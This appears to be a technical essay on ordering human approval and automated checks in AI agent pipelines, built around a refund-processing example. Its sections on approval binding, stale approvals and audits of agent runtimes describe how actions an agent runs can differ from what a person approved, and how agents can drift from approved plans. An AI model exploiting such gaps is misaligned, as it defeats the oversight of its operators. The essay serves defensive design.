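In the shop, the supervisor should go first only on questions of judgement, such as whether the photograph shows a broken blender. She gains nothing by checking herself whether order 4417 exists, so the format and duplicate rules can still run before she looks. The AI judge can run early too, as long as she doesn't see its verdict until she has recorded her own. But if she receives only the refunds it passed, she can infer its verdict, so the refunds it rejected must stay in her queue as well. This gives up part of the saving from validating first.

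To test whether reviewers should answer before seeing the AI judge's verdict, the shop can collect past refunds where the judge is known to have been right or wrong, and show them to reviewers with and without the verdict. If reviewers catch clearly more of the judge's mistakes without the verdict, they should answer first.

### When nobody has approved the validator's rules

A person should compare a validator's rules with the policy before anyone relies on its results, because a validator can run without errors and still apply the wrong rule. Suppose a language model drafts a shop's refund rules and gives customers 14 days to claim, although the shop's policy allows 30 days for broken goods. The software would then consistently reject valid claims made after day 14, and nothing unusual would appear in its log.

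*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes a case in European railway signalling where human review comes first. At the company CLEARSY, a program called a solver compares track data with rules written in formal logic. Anthropic's model Claude drafted the rules, and engineers must review the drafts before CLEARSY keeps them. They also review the definitions that the rules depend on, the table linking each rule to a clause of the official specification, and the converted data files that the solver reads. CLEARSY already required someone other than the designer to review such material, and has extended this requirement to what the model writes.

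One rule shows why this is necessary. Balises (transponders on the track) in the same group must be at least 5 metres apart. The solver multiplies distances by 100, so the rule must require 500 units. If it required 5, the solver would accept balises 5 centimetres apart and report that the data had passed. Unit errors are among the listed reasons for rejecting a draft.

Reviewers also need to know whether a rule had any relevant data to check. In a test on data with planted errors, 28 of 42 rules passed and 7 failed, with each failure matching a planted error. The other 7 had no relevant data, which the solver reports as a separate result so that nobody mistakes it for a pass.

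After the solver has run, reviewers return to decide whether the data or the rule is at fault before anyone acts on a reported failure. Lecomte and Germain have not yet published results from the human review, so their paper supports the design but does not show how many bad rules it stops.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a validator needs the rules spelled out. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI models reviewed small Python functions, each with one planted bug. When the bug broke a business convention that the code did not state, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on how obscure the convention was. In all five reviews of a function that interpolated rates, the model flagged a sorting assumption, overlooked the wrong interpolation method and declared the code correct. An earlier run accidentally included the conventions in the functions' descriptions,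 so it tested whether written specifications help instead of whether AI review works without them. Each experiment used only five functions, so the percentages are weak evidence about code in general.

If the software could work exactly as written and still pass a faulty item or fail a sound one, someone who knows the subject should trace each rule to its source and approve it before it goes into use. Each version of a rule needs this approval only once, so for a shop that handles refunds, it takes far less work than reviewing every refund.

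### When running the check is itself risky

Some checks have to run the proposed work. When an outsider proposes a change to a software project, automated tests may run the outsider's code on machines the project uses. Malicious code can then do damage before anyone has decided whether to accept the change.

GitHub lets maintainers require a person to review a change before automated tests run on it. A contributor typically works in a fork, a separate copy of the project, and submits the change as a pull request. According to GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks*, the automated jobs that such a request triggers, called workflow runs, may need approval from a maintainer with write access. The maintainer reviews the changed files, especially any that define the jobs, and approves the run if it seems safe. Owners can set the approval requirement for a repository, an organisation or an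 enterprise. GitHub deletes a run if nobody approves it within 30 days.

GitHub introduced the rule in response to abuse. In *Helping maintainers combat bad actors*, GitHub (2021) announced that a first-time contributor's workflows would not run until a collaborator with write access approved them. According to the current documentation, the requirement depends on the project's settings, so a maintainer shouldn't assume that it applies to every outsider.

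When the maintainer gives early approval, she only decides whether the code is safe to run. Someone still reviews the change before merging it, and the test results help them decide whether it is correct and worth having. Checks that read the code without executing it, such as a search for forbidden commands, can run before she looks.

A person should approve an automated check before it runs if the check could spend money, reveal secrets, contact someone or change a real record when the proposed work is bad, and a sandbox can't prevent it. Suppose a company's own coding agent rewrites the refund calculator, and the test suite has a live payment credential. An error in the new code could then pay real customers during the test. A person should inspect the code first or, better, the company should give the tests a fake payment service so that they can run safely without that inspection.

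### When a plan is cheaper to correct than its results

A mistake in a plan can spread to many actions that each look correct. Suppose the agent plans to refund all 300 buyers of a faulty batch of blenders but has the wrong batch number. Each refund is for a real order, a real customer and the right amount, so all 300 pass the format and duplicate checks. A supervisor who reads the plan first can correct the batch number by changing one line. If she finds the mistake only after reviewing the refunds at $2 each, the shop has wasted $600 of her time. If she never finds it, the shop pays out $24,000 at $80 a refund.

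Reading the plan first saves money when

chance that she changes the plan × cost of the work she would otherwise discard > cost of reading the plan

If reading a plan costs $5 and a wrong plan wastes $600, early review saves money when the reviewer changes more than one plan in 120. For a single blender refund, the plan and the action are almost the same, so reviewing both would only add cost.

Anthropic's figures, with 39% of plans rejected and 3% of permission requests, suggest that users often change plans. They don't show that people review plans more accurately, because a rejection rate combines several things:

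rejection rate = share faulty × (1 − miss rate) + share sound × false alarm rate

A rejection rate alone doesn't show how accurately people review. If 39% of plans are faulty and users reject exactly those, the rejection rate is 39% and the users have made no errors. If users can't tell good plans from bad and reject 39% of each, the rate is still 39%, but they miss 61% of the faulty plans. A 3% rejection rate for permission requests is just as ambiguous, since perfect reviewers would produce it if 3% of the requests were dangerous.

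Comparing human review of plans with human review of single permission requests requires measuring how often people catch known faults in each. Anthropic ran this test for permission requests by showing each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. That is good evidence that people review single requests badly, but Anthropic reports no matching test for plans.

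The 39% figure is more useful as a guide to cost, because for that purpose it doesn't matter whether the rejected plan was faulty. A user who rejects a sound plan because she has changed her mind still avoids paying for work she no longer wants. An unnecessary rejection does add the time needed to make a new plan.

Approving a plan doesn't make its execution safe, since the agent may depart from the plan or carry out a step incorrectly. Anthropic's classifier now checks Claude's actions by default, but the company still recommends that users personally review actions that make high-stakes changes to production systems.

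### Review at every stage

An early look seldom replaces the later checks. The shop could use all four kinds and still validate and approve the result:

| Early human decision | Validation that follows | Later human decision |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor records whether the photograph shows damage | The AI judge's verdict is compared with hers | A colleague settles disagreements |
| A manager approves the refund rules | The rules run on every refund | The supervisor reviews refunds that pass |
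| A maintainer allows tests on an outsider's code | The tests run | A reviewer approves the merge |
| The supervisor approves a plan for 300 refunds | The rules check each refund | She reads the final list before payment |

Only the photograph case reverses the order for the same item. Even there, validation still happens, and a disagreement goes to another person.

Some builders don't confine human review to one stage. *AURA* (Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky, 2026) describes a system at Disney that looks for failures in streaming recommendations and proposes code changes. The paper calls human review "a property of the pipeline, not a final-stage gate". Engineers can read the viewing sessions that the system selects, question its agents about their findings, comment on proposals and override its decisions at any stage. Software checks the language models' output throughout, for example by confirming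 that a cited session or file exists, and reports problems to the engineers.

If the system misdiagnoses why children are seeing horror promotions, it may write working code that fixes the wrong part of the recommender. The code could pass a test, and an engineer who only reviews the work at the end would have to reconstruct the diagnosis to find the mistake. An engineer who reviewed the diagnosis first could catch the mistake before the system writes the code.

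Engineers who are allowed to comment on a diagnosis can also ignore it, in which case the pipeline continues without human review at that stage. Kim and colleagues therefore make some review mandatory. A named engineer must promote a finding before it leads to action, and engineers review the resulting pull requests. Requiring review at every other stage too would add approvals and could cause approval fatigue, which makes each approval less reliable. A builder who adopts their view still has to decide which reviews to require.

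## Building a pipeline that keeps its order

Software may not follow the order chosen for its checks. A refund can change after the supervisor approves it, a slow check can finish after the payment, and forgotten code can call the payment service directly. A builder can prevent these faults by making each step require a record that only the step before it can produce. For the shop, the most important record is an approval that matches one exact refund.

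### The procedure for one refund

In the pseudocode below, `prepare` runs the checks and gets the approval, and `execute` issues the refund. Only `execute` has the payment credential, so no other code can issue a refund.

```
prepare(proposal):
    tier    = risk_tier(proposal)
    action  = apply_automatic_edits(proposal)
    tier    = stricter(tier, risk_tier(action))

    results = run_blocking_checks(action, tier)
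    if any check failed or gave no answer:
        log(proposal, action, results)
        return the reasons to the agent

    frozen  = canonical_text(action, call_id, tool_version, order_version)
    fp      = sha256(frozen)

    if tier requires a person:
        decision = ask_reviewer(frozen, results, deadline)
    else:
        decision = approval by rule
    log(fp, proposal, frozen, results, decision)

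    if decision is an approval:
        save_approval(fp, approver, expiry)
        execute(frozen)

execute(frozen):
    fp = sha256(frozen)
    lock the order record
    if no unused, unexpired approval matches fp: log and stop
    if a relevant condition has changed: void the approval, log and stop
    mark the approval as used
    response = pay(frozen, payment_key = fp)
    log(fp, response)
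```

A fixed rule assigns the risk tier before the automatic edits and again afterwards, and the stricter tier applies. Suppose the agent proposes a refund of $8,000 and an edit cuts it to the blender's price, $80. The amount is now ordinary, but the original figure suggests the agent has malfunctioned, so a person should look at it.

Every check is blocking, and one that crashes or times out counts as a failure. Once all the checks have passed, the code writes the refund as canonical text, in a fixed format with the fields in a set order and the amount in cents. It then computes a fingerprint, or hash, of that text using a function such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a short string. The same text always gives the same string, and a changed text almost certainly gives a different one.

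The supervisor sees the frozen refund and the results of the checks, not the agent's description of the refund. If the shop wants her independent opinion of the photograph, the code should hold back the AI judge's verdict until she has answered. Her approval goes into a database under the fingerprint, with her name and an expiry time. The agent must not be able to write to that database. In the low-risk tier, a rule saves the approval instead, so `execute` works the same way for every refund.

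Before paying, `execute` recomputes the fingerprint from the refund it is about to pay. If the database holds no approval for that exact text, `execute` does not pay. The lock prevents another process from refunding the same order between the last check and the payment. The code also marks the approval as used before it pays, so a crash between those two steps leaves the customer unpaid instead of paid twice. If the payment service does not respond, the shop can repeat the request with the same payment key, provided that the service ignores requests with a key it has already received.

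### Edits before checks

Many pipelines automatically change a proposal, such as by filling in a missing field or adding a standard charge. These edits must finish before validation. Suppose a rule rejects any refund above the purchase price, and an edit adds $12 for return postage. If the rule runs first, an $80 refund for an $80 blender passes, and the shop then pays $92.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on groups of machines, enforces this order. A request to create or change something passes through two phases of what Kubernetes calls admission control. Checks that may modify the request run first, and checks that only validate it run second. A rejection in either phase rejects the whole request. The order also applies to checks that a company writes and connects to the system, according to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*. A validating check therefore runs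 on the final version that the system would store (Kubernetes, 2019).

Kubernetes (2018) describes a check that runs in both phases. PodNodeSelector restricts the machines that a group of programs may use. It runs first in the modifying phase, but another plugin may later change the same field to a forbidden value. PodNodeSelector then finds that value when it runs again in the validating phase, and stops the request. The shop could also run its price rule twice. The early run would let the agent correct an excessive amount with little work, and the final run would catch any amount that a later edit had raised too high. The builder then wouldn't have to get the order of the edits exactly right.

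### One approval for one exact action

Any change to an action after approval should void the approval, even a corrected spelling in the note to the customer. If small changes were exempt, some person or program would have to decide which changes are small, and that decision could be wrong. Settling in advance which fields the fingerprint covers is simpler. The shop could leave out its internal case notes, but it should include the order, the customer, the amount, the destination card and any message that the customer will receive. If 2% of the 941 refunds that the supervisor reads changed after approval, the rule would add about 19 reviews, at a cost of about $38.

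The fingerprint also needs the tool call's identifier, because two $80 refunds on the same order would otherwise have identical fingerprints. It needs the tool's version too. Suppose an $80 refund is waiting as "8000", in cents, and a developer changes the tool so that it expects dollars. The text would stay the same, and so would a fingerprint that left out the version, but the shop would now pay $8,000.

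Some agent software already provides this kind of binding. The small open-source library ai-tool-guard computes a SHA-256 hash of the call in canonical form, and the sample code in its *approval workflows* shows the reviewer the hash beside the tool's name and arguments. Vercel's toolkit AI SDK has a stronger version, described in its *Tool Approvals*. The server signs each approval request with a secret key, and the signature covers the tool's name, the call's identifier and the arguments. If any of these changes, the server rejects the approval before the tool runs.

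AI SDK uses a signature because, in its usual setup, the customer's browser sends the whole conversation, including the approvals, back to the server at each turn. Anyone who can edit that history could invent an approval and compute a plain hash to match. A plain hash is enough to detect accidental changes if the approvals stay in a database that only the pipeline can write to. In AI SDK the signature is optional and still experimental. Without a secret key, the server checks that the arguments have the right format and applies the approval policy again, but it can't tell whether a person approved the call.

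An approval can also fail to match the action because the reviewer saw something different from what the software runs. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) software for testing AI models, guards against this for the tools it runs itself. According to UK AISI's *Tool Approval*, Inspect first converts the arguments to the types the tool expects, and a call with invalid arguments fails before the reviewer sees it. The reviewer then sees the converted arguments, and the tool runs with values that Inspect rebuilds from the text she approved. If those values would differ from the converted arguments, as when the display masks a password, the call does not run. Inspect also rejects the call if the code that formats it for the reviewer crashes, rather than showing her a fallback version to approve.

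A reviewer's correction is also a change. If the supervisor wants to pay $72 instead of $80, the code should treat her figure as a new proposal, run the checks on it and ask her to confirm the result. Inspect's built-in human approval screen avoids this problem by not letting people edit a call. Automated approvers can edit one only by returning a complete new call. If an approver alters the original call in place and then approves it, Inspect does not run it.

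GitHub applies the rule to code, but only if a project's owners ask for it. Tests that a project requires must pass on the latest version of a pull request, but human approvals survive new commits by default. The owners can turn on a setting that dismisses an approval when later commits change the code under review, so someone has to approve the new version before it can merge. Without that setting, code can merge even if a reviewer approved only the first of several versions.

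### Changes during the wait

The facts behind a refund can change after it is approved. Suppose the supervisor approves an $80 refund for order 4417 at noon, and a colleague refunds the same order over the phone at one o'clock. The approved refund hasn't changed, so its fingerprint still matches, and only a recheck of the order can stop the second payment.

Terraform, a HashiCorp tool that sets up servers and networks from written instructions, has mechanisms for both problems. It first produces a plan that lists the changes it would make, and a team can save the plan as a file. When someone applies a saved plan, Terraform performs the operations in that file. Without a saved plan, it makes a new one and asks for approval of it, as HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains.

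The order therefore depends on how a team uses the command. If engineers save a plan, review it and then apply the saved file, Terraform carries out the operations they reviewed. It does not prompt for confirmation when applying a saved plan, so the review has to happen before anyone runs the command. If they review a plan without saving it and then run the command with `-auto-approve`, Terraform makes a new plan and applies it without anyone reviewing it. HashiCorp warns that other changes made in the meantime can alter a plan's effect, and advises engineers to check the final plan again before applying it.

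Terraform detects an outdated plan by comparing version numbers. It keeps a record, called the state, of the equipment it manages, and each new copy of the state gets a higher serial number. A saved plan contains the serial number of the state it started from and an identifier for that series of records. When someone applies the plan, Terraform compares both with the latest state, according to a reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*. HCP Terraform, the company's hosted service, never applies a saved plan automatically and discards it if the state changes before someone confirms it, according to HashiCorp's *modes and options*.

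The shop can copy this method by storing the order's version number in the frozen text. The number should rise only when that order changes. If it rose with every change to any order, and the shop changed an order each minute, an approval that took more than a minute would nearly always be out of date. The narrower number doesn't reflect changes to facts stored elsewhere. Terraform's serial number has the same limitation, because it rises only when Terraform writes a new state, not when an engineer changes a server by hand. `execute` should therefore also repeat any quick check that depends on facts stored outside the order, such as whether the agent's account may still issue refunds. AI SDK similarly won't run a call that the server's policy now denies, even if the call has a validly signed approval.

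The agent may change during a long wait for an answer. For the Agents SDK used in the earlier examples, OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* recommends storing a version marker with any paused run that may wait for some time, so that the right version of the code can resume it after models, prompts or tools have changed. For the shop, a different tool version should void the approval, but a different prompt probably need not, because once the code has frozen the refund, the refund no longer depends on the prompt.

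### Settings that change the order

A team can write the procedure correctly and still run its checks in the wrong order because of a software setting. In the Agents SDK, input guardrails run in parallel with the agent by default, and setting `runInParallel` to false makes them finish before the agent starts. This only fixes the timing of the check on the customer's message. The refund still needs its own check on `initiate_refund`, because agent-level guardrails don't cover every agent in a chain.

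Developers can also set how long an approval lasts. An approval in the Agents SDK normally applies to a single call, but a developer can pass the option `always_approve`, which approves every later call to the same tool in that run. Suppose the agent works through the 300 refunds for the faulty batch of blenders in one run, and the supervisor's approval button uses this option. When she approves the first $80 refund, she also approves the other 299, worth $23,920, without seeing them. Her approval still applies if the shop saves the run and resumes it the next day. According to the JavaScript edition of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a single approval request can also contain a sequence of actions when an agent operates a computer screen, such as moving the pointer and then clicking. The approval screen therefore has to show all of them.

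Approval can also depend on a condition the developer writes. In an example from OpenAI's Python guide, an email needs approval only if its subject line contains the word "refund". An email with the subject "Your money back" would go out without review. A condition on a fixed field, such as the amount or the type of recipient, is harder to bypass by accident.

When no rule mentions a tool, AI SDK runs the call, whereas Inspect rejects it once approval is switched on. If the shop adds a tool for issuing store credit and forgets to write a rule for it, the agent can use the tool freely in AI SDK but can't use it at all in Inspect. The missing rule is therefore much easier to notice in Inspect. However, an Inspect policy can end with a line that approves everything not yet covered, as one of UK AISI's own examples does, and the new tool would then run without review there too.

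They also differ in how they handle tools that run on a model provider's servers. AI SDK's approvals do not apply to these tools. Inspect is stricter about remote tool servers that use MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools. According to UK AISI, Inspect cannot approve calls that the provider makes to such a server, so it raises an error if a team combines one with an approval policy. A builder whose software does not raise this error should list every tool the agent can reach and where each one runs.

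Upgrades can change what happens when a check fails. According to OpenAI's *Release process/changelog*, a failing tool on a local MCP server used to stop the run by default, but since version 0.8.0 of the Agents SDK, the model can receive an error message and continue. If the shop's agent calls its fraud check as such a tool, an upgrade could make the check fail open instead of closed. Setting `failure_error_function` to `None` restores the old behaviour, but any server with its own setting needs the same change. It is safer for `prepare` to call the fraud check directly, so that the model has no part in deciding how to treat a missing result.

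Sample code needs the same care. One OpenAI sample shows a blocking guardrail that stops a request only if a classifier answers "true", so a missing answer would let the request through. In another OpenAI sample, the condition is reversed, so a guardrail meant to stop requests for help with mathematics homework would let them through and stop everything else. Both samples are meant to teach the format, not to protect anything, but a builder who copies them should first try a request that the guardrail ought to stop.

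### When the reviewer does not answer

The call to `ask_reviewer` has a deadline, and the builder has to choose what happens when it passes. Published policies differ:

| Source | What is waiting | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | A change to the agent | Approve low-risk changes automatically, or send higher-risk ones to a backup approver |
| OpenAI | An action in authorised security work | Fail closed |
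| Temporal | An action that the software considers risky | Cancel it |
| HashiCorp | A saved plan in HCP Terraform | Possibly discard it after a few weeks |

The third row comes from Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, a sample for software that keeps long-running processes alive. Its time limits keep counting through a restart. A timer held only in a program's memory would be lost in a crash, leaving the refund pending forever.

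AWS and OpenAI disagree less than the table suggests. AWS worries that if a change waits for days, someone will bypass the process or forget the change, and a team can reverse a bad prompt by restoring the old one. OpenAI's advice covers agents that test computer systems for weaknesses, where a mistaken action could destroy data or reach a system outside the agreed scope. AWS also usually blocks an agent's critical actions when nobody responds. Its lowest tier of changes needs no human approval, so automatic approval matters only when a team chooses to send a low-risk change to a reviewer.

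Automatic approval looks cheap for the shop at first. After validation, 10 of the 941 refunds are faulty, so paying a refund without review costs an average of about 85 cents in faulty payments. The supervisor would have prevented 70% of that, or about 60 cents. Making a customer wait another day for her money may well cost the shop more than that in complaints.

But this average assumes that the refunds which time out are typical. Reviewers are most likely to fall behind when the queue is unusually long, which a malfunctioning agent can cause. If the agent proposed refunds for the wrong batch of 300 blenders, the extra requests would overload the reviewers, and the mistaken refunds would time out and be approved. The shop could limit automatic approvals to ordinary refunds and to 20 a day, which would cap the loss at $1,600. If a refund times out after the limit is reached, or is in a higher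 tier, the pipeline should hold it and alert a second supervisor. Holding is usually better than cancelling here, because an honest customer whose refund is cancelled gets nothing unless someone restarts the request.

### Emergency overrides

Sometimes a person has good reason to let an action through even though a check has failed or is unavailable. AWS observes that people bypass heavy approval processes in emergencies. If the pipeline has no official override, they will probably use a shared password or disable a check, and neither leaves a useful record.

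*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a working pipeline in which only human experts can override the automated checks. AI agents translate a mathematical reference work into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and the checks decide whether each translation counts as verified. An agent may correct a translation that fails, but the corrected version must also pass the checks. An expert may mark a failed translation as verified only after careful review, for example when the reference work contains a misprint. In one test set, the checks flagged 45% of the correct translations, so an agent that could override the checks would almost always have a plausible reason to do so.

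Suppose the shop's fraud service fails on the day after a product recall, with 200 customers waiting for $80 each. A manager on duty could release a list of named refunds from the fraud check alone, up to $4,000 and until six o'clock. The price rules, duplicate rules and fingerprint comparison would still run. This is safer than switching the fraud check off, which would expose every refund until somebody remembered to switch it on again. When the fraud service returns, the shop runs the missing check on the refunds it has already paid. It can't undo those payments, but it can quickly find out which customers to contact.

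Only a few named people should be able to grant an override, and nobody should grant one for a refund that they requested or will receive. The agent should have no access to the override function. But any employee who sees something wrong should be able to stop the pipeline without permission.

An override record should contain the fingerprint of each action, the skipped check and its last result, the manager's name and reason, the time, when the override expires, and what happened afterwards. Someone else should read it the next working day. If overrides become common, the shop should repair the check or lower its false alarm rate.

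The log must also distinguish permission from execution. UK AISI notes that when agents run their own tools, Inspect may approve one call and then reject another in the same response. The rejection discards both, leaving an approval in the log for a call that never ran. In the shop's log, the approval and the payment should be separate entries under the same fingerprint, so that anyone can check that an approval or an override came before each payment.

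If a faulty change to the agent caused the emergency, the shop may not need an override. AWS recommends automatically rolling back to the earlier version when quality falls below a threshold, and testing the rollback procedure every quarter. Unlike a hurried repair, the earlier version has already passed validation and approval.

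## What goes wrong when people review before automated validation

A team can accidentally put its supervisor ahead of the format and price rules. Developers who build agents with LangChain's software can add checks as hooks, which are pieces of code that run at set points. Hooks that run before the model follow the order in which the developer lists them, but hooks that run after the model follow the reverse order. According to LangChain's guide to human review, the standard review step runs after the model proposes tool calls and before any of them execute. If a developer lists validation first and human review second, and both run at that point, the supervisor sees the refund before it has been validated. LangChain also advises developers to list critical hooks first, which in this case makes them run last.

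In this setup, validation attached to the tool also runs after her decision, because the tool doesn't start until she has answered. The shop should keep that check, since it covers every call, but also run the same rules before she looks. LangChain now recommends a different mode for new agents, in which each call pauses separately as it starts. In that mode, a check around the tool runs before the review if the check comes earlier in the list. LangChain plans to make this mode the default in its next major release, so an upgrade could change the order of the shop's checks even if nobody edits the list.

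The reversed order can cause four failures, and they need different repairs.

### The shop pays a refund that nobody approved

Suppose a customer paid $450 for a stand mixer and its bowl arrived chipped. The agent proposes a $40 refund and writes the amount as "40.00", but the payment tool requires a whole number of cents.

| Step | Amount proposed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.00 | The supervisor approves $40, and the pipeline stores "order 5120: refund approved" |
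| 2 | 40.00 | The format rule rejects the call because the amount isn't in whole cents |
| 3 | 40000 | The agent rewrites the amount with one zero too many, which makes it $400 |
| 4 | 40000 | The format rule passes a whole number, and the price rule passes $400 because the mixer cost $450 |
| 5 | 40000 | The payment code finds an approval for order 5120 and pays $400 |

The customer receives $360 too much. The supervisor correctly approved $40, and the format rule correctly rejected "40.00". The agent made the error, but the supervisor would probably have noticed a $400 refund for a chipped bowl if the pipeline had shown it to her. It didn't, because the stored approval applied to the order instead of the exact refund. With the fingerprint described earlier, the payment code would have found no matching approval at step 5.

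Changes made after an approval can make it outdated even when validation comes first, but they become routine when review comes first. In the earlier example, validation stopped about 31 of every 1,000 refunds after the supervisor had approved them. Each refund the agent then corrects is a new version that still carries the old approval. If the agent got one correction in 30 wrong, the shop would risk about one wrong payment per 1,000 refunds from this cause alone.

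In some common agent software, the action that runs can differ from the one a person approved. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) audited ten agent runtimes, the software that runs agents and pauses them for approval, and found this problem in four of the eight where it could be measured. Two of the four, LangGraph and Agno, run whatever arguments are in the saved state when the agent resumes. In CrewAI, a later hook can change arguments that an earlier hook has approved. The audit focused mainly on attackers, but a hook that adds return postage to an approved refund would cause the same problem by accident. OpenAI's Agents SDK was among the three that passed, because it rejects a resumed call whose arguments have changed. The results cover each runtime's built-in approval features, and a careful team can add its own protection.

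European payment rules address a version of this problem. Kodathala and colleagues explain that the code a payer enters for a remote payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates the code. Such a link would have stopped the $400 refund, but it wouldn't cover other details the supervisor approved, such as the message to the customer.

Automatic repair can cause the same failure even if the agent doesn't retry. Suppose that, after the approval, code fixes badly formatted amounts by deleting the decimal point. It correctly turns 40.00 into 4,000 cents, but it turns 40.0 into 400 cents, so the customer receives $4 instead of $40. No check failed, so the log contains no rejection to investigate.

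Redaction, the automatic removal of private details, can change the meaning of an approved message. A supervisor might approve a note telling a customer that her refund will go to the card ending in 4471, not the one ending in 9032. If a filter then removes the digits, the customer can't tell which card to check. Redaction can also affect what the agent does next. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a guardrail that runs after a tool can replace the tool's output with a rejection message, according to OpenAI. If a guardrail replaces a payment confirmation because it contains a card number, the agent may conclude that the refund failed and propose it again. If the supervisor's approval covers the whole order, the shop could then pay the refund twice.

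A reviewer's edit can have a similar result. LangChain warns that large changes to a tool call may lead the model to reconsider its approach and run the tool several times. If the supervisor cuts the $40 refund to $30, the agent might try to issue a second refund for the other $10.

Circumstances can also change while the refund stays the same. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that approves an invoice for payment and then blocks the vendor. The approval should no longer authorise the payment, even though the amount and payee are unchanged. The paper's system ties each approval to the state of the task at the time, so a change in that state cancels the approval.

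A rejection can also lose its effect before the agent resumes. LangChain lets developers write a condition that decides which calls need review, and the software tests the condition again when the agent resumes. According to LangChain, if the condition is false by then, the software ignores the reviewer's answer and runs the tool, even if she rejected the call. Suppose the shop sends a refund to the supervisor only when the customer has made another claim in the past 24 hours. The agent proposes a refund at five in the afternoon, and she rejects it at nine the next morning. If the earlier claim is now more than 24 hours old, the shop pays the refund anyway. Conditions should therefore use facts that can't change during the wait, such as the amount in the call.

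A stale approval shows up in the log as an approval, a validation failure and a payment, in that order, with no second approval between the failure and the payment. Automatic repairs leave no such sequence, so the shop also has to compare the approved and paid refunds field by field. Confirming that an approval exists isn't enough because, as *From Approval to Execution* (2026) points out, an action rebuilt after review can keep the approval's status, identifier and tool name while doing something the approval didn't cover.

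### Reviewers look for faults that software would have found

When the supervisor goes first in the earlier example, she rejects 35 of the 50 faulty refunds. Validation alone would have stopped 80% of the 50, so about 28 of her rejections are redundant and only about seven depend on her judgement.

The duplication takes time that she could spend on harder questions. Suppose each review takes two minutes, and she spends 90 seconds checking the order number, the customer's identity, earlier refunds and the amount. That leaves 30 seconds for the photograph and the customer's account of what happened. Over 1,000 refunds, she spends 25 hours on lookups that software does for $10. If she is short of time, she may hurry through the photograph, which the rules can't check.

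Some evidence comes from software projects that use continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests each proposed change. *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* (2023) cites research by Cassee and colleagues, who found that CI saves an average of one review comment per pull request. *Repeated Builds During Code Review* (2023) also describes a fall in discussion after projects introduced CI, and the suggestion that CI acts as a "silent helper". Reviewers may comment less because the tests make some routine comments unnecessary, or because they trust a passing test too much. A count of comments can't distinguish between these explanations.

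*Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews* (2018) analysed about 578,000 automated builds and found significantly more review comments in projects that built their code often than in those that rarely did. It also found that builds prompted new reviews in 28% of 31,648 pull requests, with passing builds contributing the most. This is consistent with some reviewers waiting for the build result before reviewing a change. The difference in comments is harder to interpret, because active projects may simply build and review more.

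Developers sometimes say CI improves their focus. *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time* (2023) sorted 578 survey quotations about CI and code review. In 335 of them, developers said CI affects review, and in 87 they said it has no influence. Only 25 of the 578, about 4%, mentioned better focus on things like logic, security and design. These are opinions, and the small number may partly reflect what the developers happened to mention.

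None of these studies randomly assigned reviewers to read the same changes before or after automated checks, so they don't measure the effect of order. There is reasonable evidence that CI removes some routine discussion, but little that reviewers then make better judgements. The mix of comments doesn't settle the question either. *State-Of-The-Practice* cites a ratio of three comments about maintainability to one about whether the code works correctly. Software can find some maintainability problems, such as inconsistent formatting, but the project needs a reviewer's judgement to recognise that a design will be hard to change.

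Easy faults may help somewhat to keep the supervisor alert, since people miss more when faults are rare. However, when Becker and colleagues added known targets to a search task, misses fell only if the added targets resembled the real ones. A refund with a badly written amount looks nothing like a false claim about a broken blender, so finding many badly written amounts may not help her find false claims.

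The shop can tell from the supervisor's reasons for rejecting refunds whether she is spending her attention on errors that automated checks could catch. If most of her rejections are for wrong order numbers, duplicates and bad formats, checks for those errors should run before she reviews the refunds. Her rejections would then fall from 35 to about seven per 1,000 proposed refunds. A manager who judged her by that number would wrongly conclude that she had become less useful.

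### Each check becomes weaker because the other exists

A supervisor who knows that automated validation comes next may approve a doubtful refund, expecting the software to reject it. The people who maintain the software may also loosen its checks because a supervisor reviews refunds first. They might raise the amount at which the fraud check applies, or exempt refunds that a supervisor has already approved.

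The combined effect can cancel the benefit of a second check. If the supervisor catches 70% of the faulty refunds and validation catches 80% of those she misses, the shop pays 3 of the 50. If she catches only 50% because she expects validation to find the rest, it pays 5. If the maintainers then loosen the rules so that validation catches only 60%, the shop pays 10 (50 × 0.5 × 0.4), the same number as with validation alone at its original strength.

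Putting human review first also gives the maintainers a reason to loosen the validation rules. When validation runs first, about a third of its rejections are false alarms. When it runs after the supervisor has removed most of the faulty refunds, it rejects 12 faulty refunds and 19 sound ones, so about three in five rejections are false alarms. Every rejection contradicts an approval the supervisor has just given. The list of rejections therefore makes the software look much less accurate, although its accuracy hasn't changed.

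Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers shows how much a second check adds when both checks tend to miss the same things. Anthropic also ran its auto mode classifier on the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It reports the totals and the number that only one side stopped, from which the rest follows:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

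The classifier alone stopped 937 commands (89.0%). Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 (89.6%). The testers refused 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, instead of 6. Chance would not usually produce a gap this large if every command was different, but that is less certain if many testers saw the same command.

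This test measures shared blind spots by comparing separate decisions about the same commands. Anthropic didn't vary whether the testers expected another check to follow, so the figures can't show whether people become less careful when they expect one.

The experiment with veterinary radiologists is closer to the shop's reversed order, because the radiologists who answered first soon knew that a second opinion would follow each answer. They seldom changed their answers and were about as accurate as the other group, so there is no sign that they treated their first answers as rough drafts. But both groups used AI, so the experiment can't rule out a small loss of care in both. The radiologists also made the final decision themselves, whereas the shop's supervisor can tell herself that validation will decide.

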